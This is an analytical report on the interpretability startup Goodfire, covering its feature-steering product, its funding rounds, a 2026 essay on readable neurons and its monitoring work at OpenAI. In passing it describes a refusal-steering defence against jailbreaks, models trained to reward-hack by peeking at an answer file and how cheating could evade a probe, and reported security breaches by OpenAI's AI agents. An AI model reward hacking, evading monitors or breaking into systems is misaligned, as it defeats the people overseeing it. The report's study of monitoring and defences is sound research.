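Here $f_{t,i}$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$, $s$ is the model's raw score for the token it produced, and $\bar{s}$ is the average raw score over all possible tokens. Each derivative estimates how much a slight increase in the feature would raise that token's score relative to the average, and the sum combines these estimates over the whole text. Goodfire was therefore choosing features partly by their effect on the output, eight months before Arad and colleagues argued that AxBench should have done the same. The estimate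 holds only for small changes, so a feature with a high sum could still work poorly when a user turned it all the way up.

Goodfire let users set a feature anywhere between its highest recorded activity and the negative of that value. Anthropic had clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum. Multiples from different models are hard to compare, but Goodfire's limit is consistent with wanting to keep the chatbot usable.

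Goodfire reported that some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The company guessed that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an SAE trained on one layer captures only part of them. Goodfire also found that turning a behaviour up usually took one feature, but turning one down often meant setting several features to negative values, perhaps because the model has near-duplicate features or compensates in later layers. This is a problem for safety because a developer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour has to turn it down, which is harder. Goodfire also claimed in its summary that it had kept the damage to the model's performance low, but the post contains no benchmark scores to support this.

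Two months later Ho set out the commercial argument in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. He presented steering as an addition to prompting, for cases where rewording the prompt no longer helps. He argued that a developer can set a conciseness feature to any strength, whereas a prompt either asks for short answers or does not, and he included a chart of average reply length at different strengths. He suggested that a company with ten customer groups could adjust a few features for each group instead of maintaining ten prompts. He also imagined a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects that the customer is angry.

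Ho's argument is weakest in its comparison with prompting. His chart measured only steering, though a prompt can also ask for 50 words or 200. His claim that prompting cannot match some of these uses was a prediction about a product few people had tried. Durmus's small comparison, published a month earlier, had found neither method clearly better.

### Ember

Goodfire launched Ember in December 2024 as a hosted service, so customers' software sent requests to models running on Goodfire's computers. It offered two models, Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire named the technology company Rakuten and two AI safety organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, as early users.

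Customers could search for a feature by name, or supply pairs of good and bad conversations and let Ember find the features that separated them. They could also use Auto Steer, which chose features and their strengths from a short written description of the desired behaviour. SiliconANGLE's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raises $50M in funding* (2025) gives the example of a request for puns in every answer. A customer could also put that request in an ordinary prompt, so Auto Steer was worth paying for only if steering did something a prompt could not.

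Ember could be set to apply a change only under certain conditions, which was a possible advantage. Goodfire's most safety-related example was a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. When Ember detected a jailbreak pattern, it turned up the model's refusal feature. The company tested this on jailbreak prompts from the public StrongREJECT dataset and claimed the method could make a model drastically more robust without affecting its performance, speed or cost.

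Independent evidence from the same period is less favourable. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering refusal features made Phi-3 Mini, another small model, better at resisting jailbreaks but could lower its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Goodfire's version might avoid much of this damage because it steers only when it detects an attack, but that depends on how often it misclassifies harmless requests as attacks. The launch announcement doesn't give that rate.

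Goodfire called another demonstration removing knowledge. As Mehta describes it, a user turned down features related to celebrities, and the model then described Brad Pitt only as "a very interesting character". Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the information is presumably still available to anyone who can switch the steering off. A developer could reasonably use this method to stop a chatbot from gossiping, but it would be a poor way to prevent people from getting instructions for a weapon.

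Ember could also read features without changing them. Goodfire classified the sentiment of financial text with a decision tree built on three features, among them "business expansion" and "gradual improvement", and reported 75 per cent accuracy. That figure is hard to judge without the share of positive and negative texts or the score of a simple alternative.

### A pirate on the Andromeda Galaxy

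Goodfire's own researchers ran the most informative test. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while turning up a feature that made it talk like a pirate. Claude rated each answer from 0 to 100 for whether it was coherent and sounded like a pirate.

At a steering strength of 0.4, some pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many facts were wrong, and the model was giving measurements in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false, but Claude still rated the answer highly because nobody had asked it to check the facts.

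This example covers one question and one feature, so it can't give a rate of damage. It does show the damage building up gradually while the answers stay fluent, so a casual user could easily miss it. McGrath and colleagues said they did not know how steering harms the model's recall of facts. They pointed out the judge's mistake themselves, but Goodfire's general test of steering quality, described a few weeks later in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, again used a Claude model as the judge. It scored coherence and relevance to the task, with no separate score for accuracy.

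They also reported that Ember's two uses, steering and classification, had conflicting requirements. Steering seemed to work best with smaller SAEs that kept fewer features active and were placed in the middle of the model, while classification probably needed larger ones near the start or end. The jailbreak defence does both, since it has to recognise an attack and then steer the model.

In a 2026 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Balsam suggested why Ember's steering worked only in a narrow range. Some concepts seem to lie along curves. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, for example, a straight push from Monday towards Friday passes through the middle of the circle, which represents no day. This puts the model in a state it never normally enters, and it may produce gibberish.

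Some press coverage of Ember went well beyond what these tests support. SiliconANGLE wrote that developers could find the components behind an inaccurate answer and disable them, but in the pirate test, steering made the answers inaccurate.

### What investors said they were paying for

Lightspeed Venture Partners led the seed round, a startup's first substantial investment. Its partner Nnamdi Iregbulem gave a commercial reason, quoted in *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024). He expected Goodfire's tools to become a basic building block of AI development and to let developers interact with models in new ways. Mehta later presented the round as a bet on infrastructure for safer deployment and quoted Iregbulem in support, but Iregbulem did not mention safety in that statement. The safety claim came from the founders. Ho said in the announcement that editable models would lead to safer and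 more reliable technology.

Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) is the fullest explanation from any investor for backing Goodfire. Deedy Das, who wrote it and joined Goodfire's board, asks whether readers would fly in a plane without knowing how its autopilot behaves. He argues that AI will be everywhere and that people will not want black boxes to govern their lives. This is partly an argument about safety and partly a forecast of demand, because people who distrust opaque models may pay for tools that explain them. Das also praises the founders and early employees at length, describes Ember as a product that can precisely shape a model's behaviour, and mentions Goodfire's work with the Arc Institute on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

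In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Das described the company in more plainly commercial terms, as helping businesses understand, guide and control their AI systems. In the same announcement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for turning black-box networks into understandable, steerable systems, and described this as a critical foundation for developing powerful AI responsibly. Of the investors quoted, he appealed most directly to safety.

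Work-Bench, which invested in both rounds, wrote in a 2026 post that it had known Ho for more than eight years, had backed him at RippleMatch, and had sketched ideas with him on a whiteboard in Goodfire's earliest days. It described the investment as rooted in community and long-term conviction.

| Investor | Part in the two rounds | Commercial control | Scientific value | Safety | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
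| Lightspeed | Led the seed, joined the Series A | Main reason | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Menlo Ventures | Joined the seed, led the Series A | Strong | Evo 2 given as an example | Discomfort with black boxes | Strong |
| Anthropic | Joined the Series A | Steerable systems | Not mentioned | Strong | Not mentioned |
| Work-Bench | Joined both | Not given as a reason | Not given as a reason | Not given as a reason | Main reason |

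The last column matters because an investor betting on people needs little evidence about steering. In July 2025, Ho estimated in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. By April 2025 Goodfire had hired Lee Sharkey, an early developer of SAEs for language models, and Nick Cammarata, who had started OpenAI's interpretability team with Chris Olah. An investor who thought the field would become valuable could invest in its scarcest resource, researchers, without deciding whether features or some other method would succeed.

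Nobody in these statements claimed that Goodfire could show that a dangerous behaviour was absent (claim 5). Menlo came closest to overclaiming on claim 3, that steering is reliable and harmless, when Das wrote that Goodfire enabled previously impossible "brain surgery" on neural networks. Later in 2025, Ho said in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* that his team could steer models reasonably well in certain situations but had not "quite cracked" precise edits without unintended side effects. Ho's account fairly describes the pirate test and is hard to reconcile with Das's claim.

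Ember's list prices also suggest that investors were paying for future products. Mehta reported that Goodfire charged $1.90 per million tokens for the larger Llama and capped each organisation at 50,000 tokens a minute. A customer using the full allowance all year would use about 26 billion tokens and pay roughly $50,000, so Goodfire would have needed about 1,000 such customers to earn $50 million in a year. Large customers may have negotiated other terms, and Mehta wrote that usage was nearly tripling every month, but current sales under these limits do not explain a $200 million valuation.

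### Did Golden Gate Claude influence the money?

No investor mentions Golden Gate Claude in any of these statements, and neither does Goodfire in its two funding announcements. This is only weak evidence that the demo had no influence, since investors may have mentioned it in private. Menlo did have an easy opportunity to mention it, though, because Das's post was about steering and introduced Anthropic, which had made the best-known steering demonstration, as a partner in the round.

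The founders changed careers before the Golden Gate Claude demo, so it can't have been their reason. It could have influenced the seed round, which Goodfire announced 12 weeks after the demo. The investors probably agreed to terms well before the announcement, but Goodfire could still have used the demo as an example in a pitch in June or July.

Deng used the phrase "brain surgery" in the seed announcement eight months before Das did. Ho also explained the comparison to VentureBeat in *Goodfire raises $7M for its brain surgery-like AI observability platform*: map the brain, find the part that causes the problem, then operate. Menlo most likely took the phrase from Goodfire. Goodfire may have taken it from Anthropic, which had called the clamp in its demo a "surgical change", but surgery is an obvious metaphor for anyone who edits a neural network.

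Goodfire's technical work also relied on older research. Its September post cites Anthropic's 2023 paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, but not the paper by Templeton and colleagues. The company took most of its training settings from an update that Anthropic's team published in April 2024, a month before the demo.

Ho did credit that paper in the Sequoia interview. He called it and Anthropic's 2023 paper a big moment for the field because they showed that researchers could extract readable concepts from large networks without labelling examples by hand. He immediately added that the concepts were not yet clean and that people could not edit them very well. If the events of May 2024 helped Goodfire, Ho's explanation suggests that the evidence that SAEs scale was what helped, and that Golden Gate Claude was at most a vivid illustration of it. A talk in Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*, from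 autumn 2025, uses Golden Gate Claude as an illustration too, taking it as its example of steering.

The seed round has plenty of other possible explanations. Ho had already built a company that raised about $80 million, McGrath had helped to found the interpretability team at a leading laboratory, and two of the investors already knew the founders (Work-Bench through RippleMatch, and South Park Commons through McGrath's membership). Investors were also putting large sums into many kinds of AI startups. A team with this record might well have raised $7 million in 2024 for an AI product unrelated to features.

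Mehta's profile lists Tilde, another startup founded in 2024 that used SAEs to control models, and says it had raised $8 million, slightly more than Goodfire's seed. Tilde released its tool a week before Goodfire announced Ember. The similar sums suggest that investors liked the whole category. The demo could have made it more attractive, but so could the wider boom. A better test would compare startups with founders of similar standing that raised money for interpretability shortly before and shortly after May 2024, but there are probably too few of them.

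The demo mattered less for the Series A because Menlo had held shares in Goodfire since the seed round and could watch the company hire researchers, release Ember and work with the Arc Institute. Goodfire said it would spend the new money on research and on developing Ember with customers. It announced no commitment to produce steering demonstrations or to meet a safety test.

A couple of Goodfire's customers discovered the company through Balsam and McGrath's August 2024 appearance on The Cognitive Revolution, according to the introduction to the podcast's *Don't Fight Backprop*. The podcast has an obvious interest in the story, but this is still a more direct link between a public event and income than any documented for Golden Gate Claude.

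### Anthropic's several roles

The signs that would have encouraged an outsider in April 2025 were not independent of each other. They were a striking demo from a leading laboratory, an investment by that laboratory, praise from its chief executive, and a large round led by an established venture firm.

Anthropic, which made Golden Gate Claude, and Menlo co-led the Anthology Fund, a $100 million programme for startups. Menlo wrote that its seed investment in Goodfire was one of the fund's first. The investment connected Anthropic to Goodfire's funding within three months of the demo, although Menlo did not explain how much say Anthropic had in choosing Goodfire. Goodfire was also the first company to move from the fund to a full Series A, which Menlo led and Anthropic joined.

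Anthropic's investment in Goodfire was its first in another startup, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI’s ‘Internal Thoughts’*, which cited The Information. The Chinese technology site IT之家, also relaying The Information, put the amount at $1 million in a November 2026 report on Goodfire's later talks with OpenAI. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* says the money came through the Anthology Fund, but Menlo, which co-leads the fund and is more likely to know, called it a direct investment.

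On either account, Anthropic's investment was small. It made up 2 per cent of the round and, at a $200 million valuation, would buy half a per cent of the company or slightly less. It was also small for Anthropic, which had raised more than $8 billion by then. Anthropic's name probably helped Goodfire more than its money did, because other investors could see the investment as an endorsement by people who understood the technology.

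Treating related signals as independent can make an investor much too confident. Suppose an investor gives Goodfire a 20 per cent chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks that each of three signals (the demo, Anthropic's investment and Menlo's lead) should double the odds. If the signals are independent, the odds become 8 to 4, or about 67 per cent. If all three reflect a single judgement by Anthropic that features are promising, the odds should double only once, to 2 to 4, or about 33 per cent. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between, since Menlo did its own research and was close to the company.

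Menlo had its own interest in a high price for the new round, which raised the value of the shares it already held. The technical endorsements were not entirely independent of the company either. Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher, praised Goodfire in the seed announcement and was working there by April 2025. Apollo Research was one of Ember's first users, and Sharkey, who co-founded Apollo, had also joined Goodfire by April. Such overlaps can arise in small fields without bad faith, but they are a reason for outsiders to discount the praise.

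### The case for trusting the insiders

The same connections can support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic had access to the model, the SAEs and the failed experiments that no outside investor could see. It had also measured steering's side effects in its October 2024 study, and it still invested six months later, so it is very unlikely to have been misled by its own Golden Gate Claude demo. Funding from people who know a method's faults in detail may be better evidence for an investor than the enthusiasm of someone who has only seen the demo.

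Menlo's investment also carried some weight because the firm had watched Goodfire for eight months before leading the second round. Lightspeed, Work-Bench and South Park Commons all invested again. Early investors can see a startup's customers and internal results, and other investors tend to notice if they decline to put in more money.

Insiders are well placed to judge whether a team is strong and its research is progressing, but they are less reliable on whether steering beats a well-written prompt for paying customers. Outsiders could test that on open models, and Menlo's post did not discuss it. An investment of $1 million is also small for a company of Anthropic's size. It could reflect real confidence, but it could also be an inexpensive way to follow a promising company's research.

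In February 2026 Goodfire retired both its public steering interface and the API behind Ember. That same month it raised money at more than six times its Series A valuation. These events fit the view that its earlier investors had backed the team more than the product.

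## Goodfire in 2026: a $1.25 billion valuation and talks with OpenAI

Goodfire announced its third funding round on 5 February 2026, the month it retired its public steering tools. It raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation. B Capital, an investor in the previous round, led this one. The announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, names eight other investors, including Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It does not name Anthropic, although the list ends with "and others".

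In April 2025, Goodfire called Ember its flagship platform (SVDaily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025), but its 2026 announcement doesn't mention Ember, SAEs or feature steering. The announcement describes a "model design environment", a platform for analysing models, improving their behaviour and monitoring them in use. Goodfire offered this platform to a few selected partners, whereas it had charged customers by the token for Ember.

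### What the company offered as proof

The most striking result came from biology. Prima Mente, a Goodfire partner, had built a large model of epigenetic data, which records chemical marks that affect how genes behave. Goodfire examined the model's internals and said it had found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It called this "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model. Goodfire traced the idea to a paper co-written by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, in which researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

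Biomarkers have an advantage over a steered chatbot as evidence, because doctors don't have to trust any theory about the model to test whether the markers distinguish people with Alzheimer's from people without it. The announcement doesn't report an independent check, so for now this is a company's claim about its own work. Even a confirmed biomarker would be weak evidence about whether a language model is safe.

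For its second result, Goodfire used interpretability to guide a language model's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and cut the model's hallucinations by half. That could mean a fall from 20 to 10 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent. A model can also make fewer false statements by declining to answer more often, so a customer would want to know how useful the model remained.

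Nine months later Goodfire described a related technique for discouraging cheating. It uses probes, which are small detectors trained to recognise one concept in a model's internal activity. Astral Codex Ten explains the simplest version, which it calls "the dumbest possible technique". A researcher records the model's activity on many texts about cats and averages the records to get a direction, which is (0.8, 0, 0.35) in the post's three-neuron example. A probe can score new activity by multiplying each entry by the matching entry in the direction and adding the results. Activity of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) would score 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, and activity of (0.1, 0.9, 0) would score only 0.08. This method requires some examples of the concept but doesn't require an SAE.

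Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, reported the new work for TIME. Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Ordinary training rewarded success so effectively that the models learned to peek almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe to penalise cheating during training, and said that this sharply reduced it. In a simplified form, the reward for one puzzle is

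$$R = s - \lambda p$$

where $s$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $p$ is the probe's score for cheating, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

In an invented example with $\lambda = 1$, a model that always peeks and gets a probe score of 0.9 earns 0.1 per puzzle. A model that solves 40 per cent of the puzzles honestly, with a probe score of zero, earns an average of 0.4, so training favours honesty. But if the model finds a way of cheating that the probe scores at only 0.2, it earns 0.8, and training favours cheating. The probe therefore has to recognise kinds of cheating that were not in the examples used to build it.

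Goodfire had tried the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones. Thomas Fel, a co-author, told Booth that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, which would make probes easier to read. Results on a frontier model would test that prediction. Booth's examples of concepts that probes detect were reward hacking and the Golden Gate Bridge, the subject of Anthropic's demo two and a half years earlier.

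### How much of this is feature steering?

The table compares Ember with the later uses, and counts only changes made while the model runs as steering.

| Use | What Goodfire does with the model's internals | Steering? |
|---|---|---|
| Ember, 2024 | Turns SAE features up or down for customers | Yes |
| Alzheimer's biomarkers | Reads what a biological model has learned | No |
| Fewer hallucinations | Uses internal signals to guide retraining | No, training changes the weights |
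| Less cheating | Uses a probe's score as part of the reward | No, training changes the weights |

Goodfire may still steer features in private to check its interpretations, but steering was no longer its public product. The company had kept Ember's broader idea that access to a model's internals helps people control it. In June 2026 it published research on a monitor that uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Logits are part of the model's output, so such a monitor doesn't need to look at features.

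This change fits the evidence on steering. SAE features had performed worse than prompts in nearly every comparison, and damage to the model's other abilities mattered most to paying customers. A training method can have drawbacks too, but they arise once, during training, and the developer can measure the finished model before releasing it. Investors who joined in February 2026 therefore bought into a different business from the one Lightspeed had backed in 2024, although the founders and much of the pitch about opening black boxes were the same.

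### Are neurons readable after all?

On 15 October 2026 Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata that disputes the main reason for training SAEs. Cammarata had helped create the view he disputes. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made InceptionV1's cat and car neuron a standard example of a single neuron with unrelated meanings. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he worked on tools that could explain very few of a language model's neurons.

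The essay proposes a simpler account of the cat and car neuron. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and saw that cat faces and the fronts of cars share a V shape. The neuron also responds to foxes, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes move its activity in the opposite direction. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports his remark that he noticed this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

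The better evidence for the explanation is that it also covers a fox and a pool table and excludes the face of a dobermann. A sceptic could dismiss a similarity between only two pictures, since almost any two have something in common. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. The dispute is partly about whether detecting both counts as a single meaning because they share a shape.

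Cammarata calls the general pattern "recursive generalization". As a neuron develops during training, it acquires related offshoots, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to words beginning with "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali. These seemed unrelated, as superposition predicts, but when Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too.

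Beyond such examples, his evidence comes from audits in which he and AI tools tried to explain many neurons. The 2023 result should be considered alongside those audits.

| Model and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 307,200 neurons | OpenAI's tools could explain about 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 neurons chosen at random | About 70% have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron "poles" | About 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained |

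The GPT-2 XL figures come from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, warned against treating the change from 1.7 to 90 per cent as a like-for-like improvement. The two numbers describe different models. The comparison within GPT-2 XL is closer, but the two audits used different tools and may have applied different standards. Sampling error is a smaller problem, since a random sample of 500 puts the 70 per cent figure within about four points either way, if the judgements about each neuron are right.

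The 90 per cent figure is for poles, and a pole appears to be one side, positive or negative, of a neuron's activity. If every neuron has two poles and 10 per cent of poles lack one main job, then between 10 and 20 per cent of neurons have at least one such pole. Even a neuron whose poles each have one main job could do a different job on each side, so the share of neurons with a single meaning could be well below 90 per cent.

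### The status of the claim, and the objections

Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis and the language-model audit preliminary. His argument has four increasingly ambitious steps. He first argues that networks learn by one principle, generalisation, so nothing prevents ordinary scientific study of their parts. Second, he claims that this study goes better than most people expect with modern models and tools. Third, he claims that it gets easier as explanations accumulate, because each known neuron limits what its neighbours can mean. Finally, he suggests that such study might be most of what interpretability needs, a step he labelled "highly speculative".

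Goodfire promised a technical paper with details of the experiments, including results from Kimi K3, a much larger model. The paper does not seem to have followed quickly, since a November 2026 preprint that examines one of the essay's experiments cites only the essay. Until the technical paper appears, nobody outside the company can check how the auditors decided that a neuron had "one main job".

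The main technical objection concerns that decision. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of the examples still looked to him like neurons with more than one meaning.

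Nanda also doubted that readable neurons could guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks might be part of a plan to take over the world whenever they fired together. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Labeling every neuron would help greatly in searching for such a plan, but it wouldn't show that none existed. Cammarata's third step partly answers this doubt, since a well-mapped network may leave little room for hidden meanings, but he hasn't yet shown how little.

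People's reactions depended on how close they were to the research. thezvi quotes a post in which Evžen Wybitul observed that OpenAI staff from outside interpretability were ecstatic, while interpretability researchers thought the essay was fine. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon expected people to remember it as "a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought it might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. thezvi took a middle view and thought the essay was good work that some readers had hyped.

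Ball was more guarded in a longer piece, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*. He wrote that interpretability was still very far from solved, and that Cammarata might be wrong about the finding or about its meaning. If interpretability were solved, Ball imagined, developers could "simply deactivate or de-emphasize" the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deception, and watch the model in use through something close to a perfect brain scan. Anthropic had attached much the same hope to Golden Gate Claude.

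### What it would mean for SAE features

If Cammarata is right, the original argument for SAEs weakens, because researchers trained them to untangle neurons they believed they could not read. Neurons would also have practical advantages because they are already part of the model. Researchers wouldn't have to train a dictionary or discard the activity its reconstruction misses, and neurons stay the same, while SAE features change with the size of the SAE.

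There is also a complete list of neurons, but nobody has one for Claude's features. An auditor can therefore report how many neurons are still unexplained. This would make it easier to measure progress on claim 4, that the known parts cover what matters for safety, though Nanda's point about combinations would still apply.

The essay doesn't undermine the bridge experiment itself. Anthropic trained its SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons. A direction in the stream could represent the bridge while many narrow neurons contribute to that direction. Under either theory, turning up the direction would make the model talk about the bridge.

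Cammarata's view counts more strongly against the hope, encouraged by the demo, that a developer might find a feature for deception and turn it down. He considers "deception" a useful starting point, but expects the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have finer structure that matters for alignment. He argues that mapping the whole network may be easier than extracting one vague concept from it. On that view, a single "deception" feature might summarize many mechanisms, and turning it down could affect only some of them.

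### Scar, Simba and eighteen neurons

In the essay's own demonstration, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the film *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons associated with the film, the model answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. Like the bridge demo, this supports claim 2, since an intervention changed the output in a way that fits the label. It also has a published control, which the public bridge demo lacked.

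Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much an experiment like this reveals. Yavuz studied groups of 12 neurons in four smaller open models. The groups were small enough to test all 4,096 subsets of each. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons or claim to refute the result.

The first study shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual check, a comparison with random neurons, and still have little to do with the subject. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activity with values from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly constant from question to question, so the model depended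 on them but didn't use them to represent any particular city.

The second study came closer to Goodfire's example. For two-step questions such as the one about *The Lion King*, Yavuz copied the activity of 12 neurons from the first step alone, where the answer is "Simba". Across three models, the reply then began with the first step's answer in 26 of 32 cases, and never did when Yavuz changed random neurons instead. For the *Lion King* question, as few as four, seven or eight of the 12 neurons, depending on the model, were enough to shift the model's preference.

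In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group shifted the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each shift it alone. Values copied from a different two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption. These results support the idea that small groups of neurons can carry content, but they also suggest that "the Lion King neurons" may be one of several selections that would work. Testing every subset of Goodfire's 18 neurons would take 262,144 runs, which a company with its resources could plausibly do.

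### The talks with OpenAI

A month after the essay, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire. According to *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

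The fullest account of what followed is IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a summary of The Information's story. People familiar with the talks said a senior OpenAI executive had proposed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, or reaching some other commercial arrangement. The companies did not agree on a sale, and Goodfire's managers reportedly thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers could be worth more in the long run.

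A second article, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, added that Altman was "particularly interested" in Cammarata's work during the talks. Reports of the price and the executive's proposal rely on unnamed sources, and the reason the talks failed and Altman's interest rely on the same outlet's reporting. A price mentioned in talks is also weaker evidence of value than a price paid. It still suggests that at least one senior person at OpenAI thought Goodfire was worth far more than the price its investors had paid within the previous nine months.

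### Goodfire inside OpenAI

The two companies announced a smaller arrangement. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce for the first phase of its "embedded assessments". Outside experts would work with some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training).

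Goodfire's role is to place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unexpected behaviour and improve alignment. IT之家 reports that the company calls this "model forensics" and hopes to catch problems that conventional monitoring misses. This work uses interpretability for safety, but only to detect problems, so it falls short of claim 5. The announced work includes no steering product.

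On 12 September, Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to independent evaluators with employee-level access. thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements' terms fell well short of that pledge. The engagements were short pilots, and the assessors had no access to OpenAI's Slack messages and could talk to only some employees. None of the four assessments would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling what it had agreed to under the White House Accord, a separate voluntary agreement.

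Three former OpenAI safety researchers also objected, saying the structure made it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that shortly before he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise.

Goodfire's arrangement is the least like an audit. Apollo is to publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire also hopes to sell to OpenAI, which recently considered buying it, so it has a commercial reason to keep the relationship friendly. Its findings are no less useful to OpenAI's engineers for that, but they are not an independent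 assessment.

### A research claim or a security problem?

OpenAI probably first became interested in Goodfire because the breaches left it needing tools to understand its own models. Cammarata's claim may also have impressed OpenAI's leaders, but Altman and others were talking to Goodfire during the summer, so the essay's publication on 15 October cannot have begun the talks.

The research could still have mattered before it was public. Cammarata had worked at OpenAI, and roon wrote in a post about the essay that Cammarata had told him of breakthroughs and had been "underselling" them. If Altman heard about the work in a similar way, the research influenced him, but it wasn't a funding signal as this report uses the term, because that requires a public event. The enthusiasm of OpenAI's staff in October could have raised Goodfire's standing there, but by then the company was already well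 known to the people who mattered.

Goodfire agreed to monitor a training run and trace unexpected behaviour. That work also fits the breaches, since a laboratory would want it after its agents had broken into other people's systems. The fit is not conclusive, because OpenAI signed with three other organisations on the same day and had a public pledge to answer. It would probably have needed some kind of assessors even if Cammarata had never written his essay.

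The breaches explain the reported price less well. OpenAI got Goodfire's researchers and platform for this work without buying the company, so needing help with monitoring would not by itself justify $5 billion. A buyer at that price presumably expected the research to become much more valuable, or wanted the team for itself. Cammarata's work and the shortage of interpretability researchers are both plausible reasons for such an expectation. IT之家 places the contacts in the summer but does not date the offer, so it is unclear whether the executive named the price before or after learning of Cammarata's results.

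## What philanthropic and public funders said they were paying for

Philanthropic funders were paying for interpretability research years before Golden Gate Claude, and none of the grant descriptions or interpretability criteria discussed here mentions the demonstration. But the largest funder followed the published research on features and steering, including the studies that found problems. By early 2025 it wanted applicants to show that looking inside a model could achieve something simpler methods could not.

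That funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of public figures and estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 AI safety grants at about $400 million. That is roughly 70 per cent of the total for the eleven funders listed, although the list counts some money twice.

### Open Philanthropy's grants before and after May 2024

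In October 2021, *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (Bergal, 2021) invited proposals on four topics, including interpretability. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered each applicant up to $1 million over two years.

Chris Olah, whose team at Anthropic later built Golden Gate Claude, wrote the section on interpretability (Olah 2021, *Interpretability*). He asked for progress towards "reverse engineering" trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had anticipated. Developers can't write tests for problems nobody has thought of, so Olah's goal belongs with claims 4 and 5, that the known features cover what matters and that a dangerous behaviour is absent or blocked.

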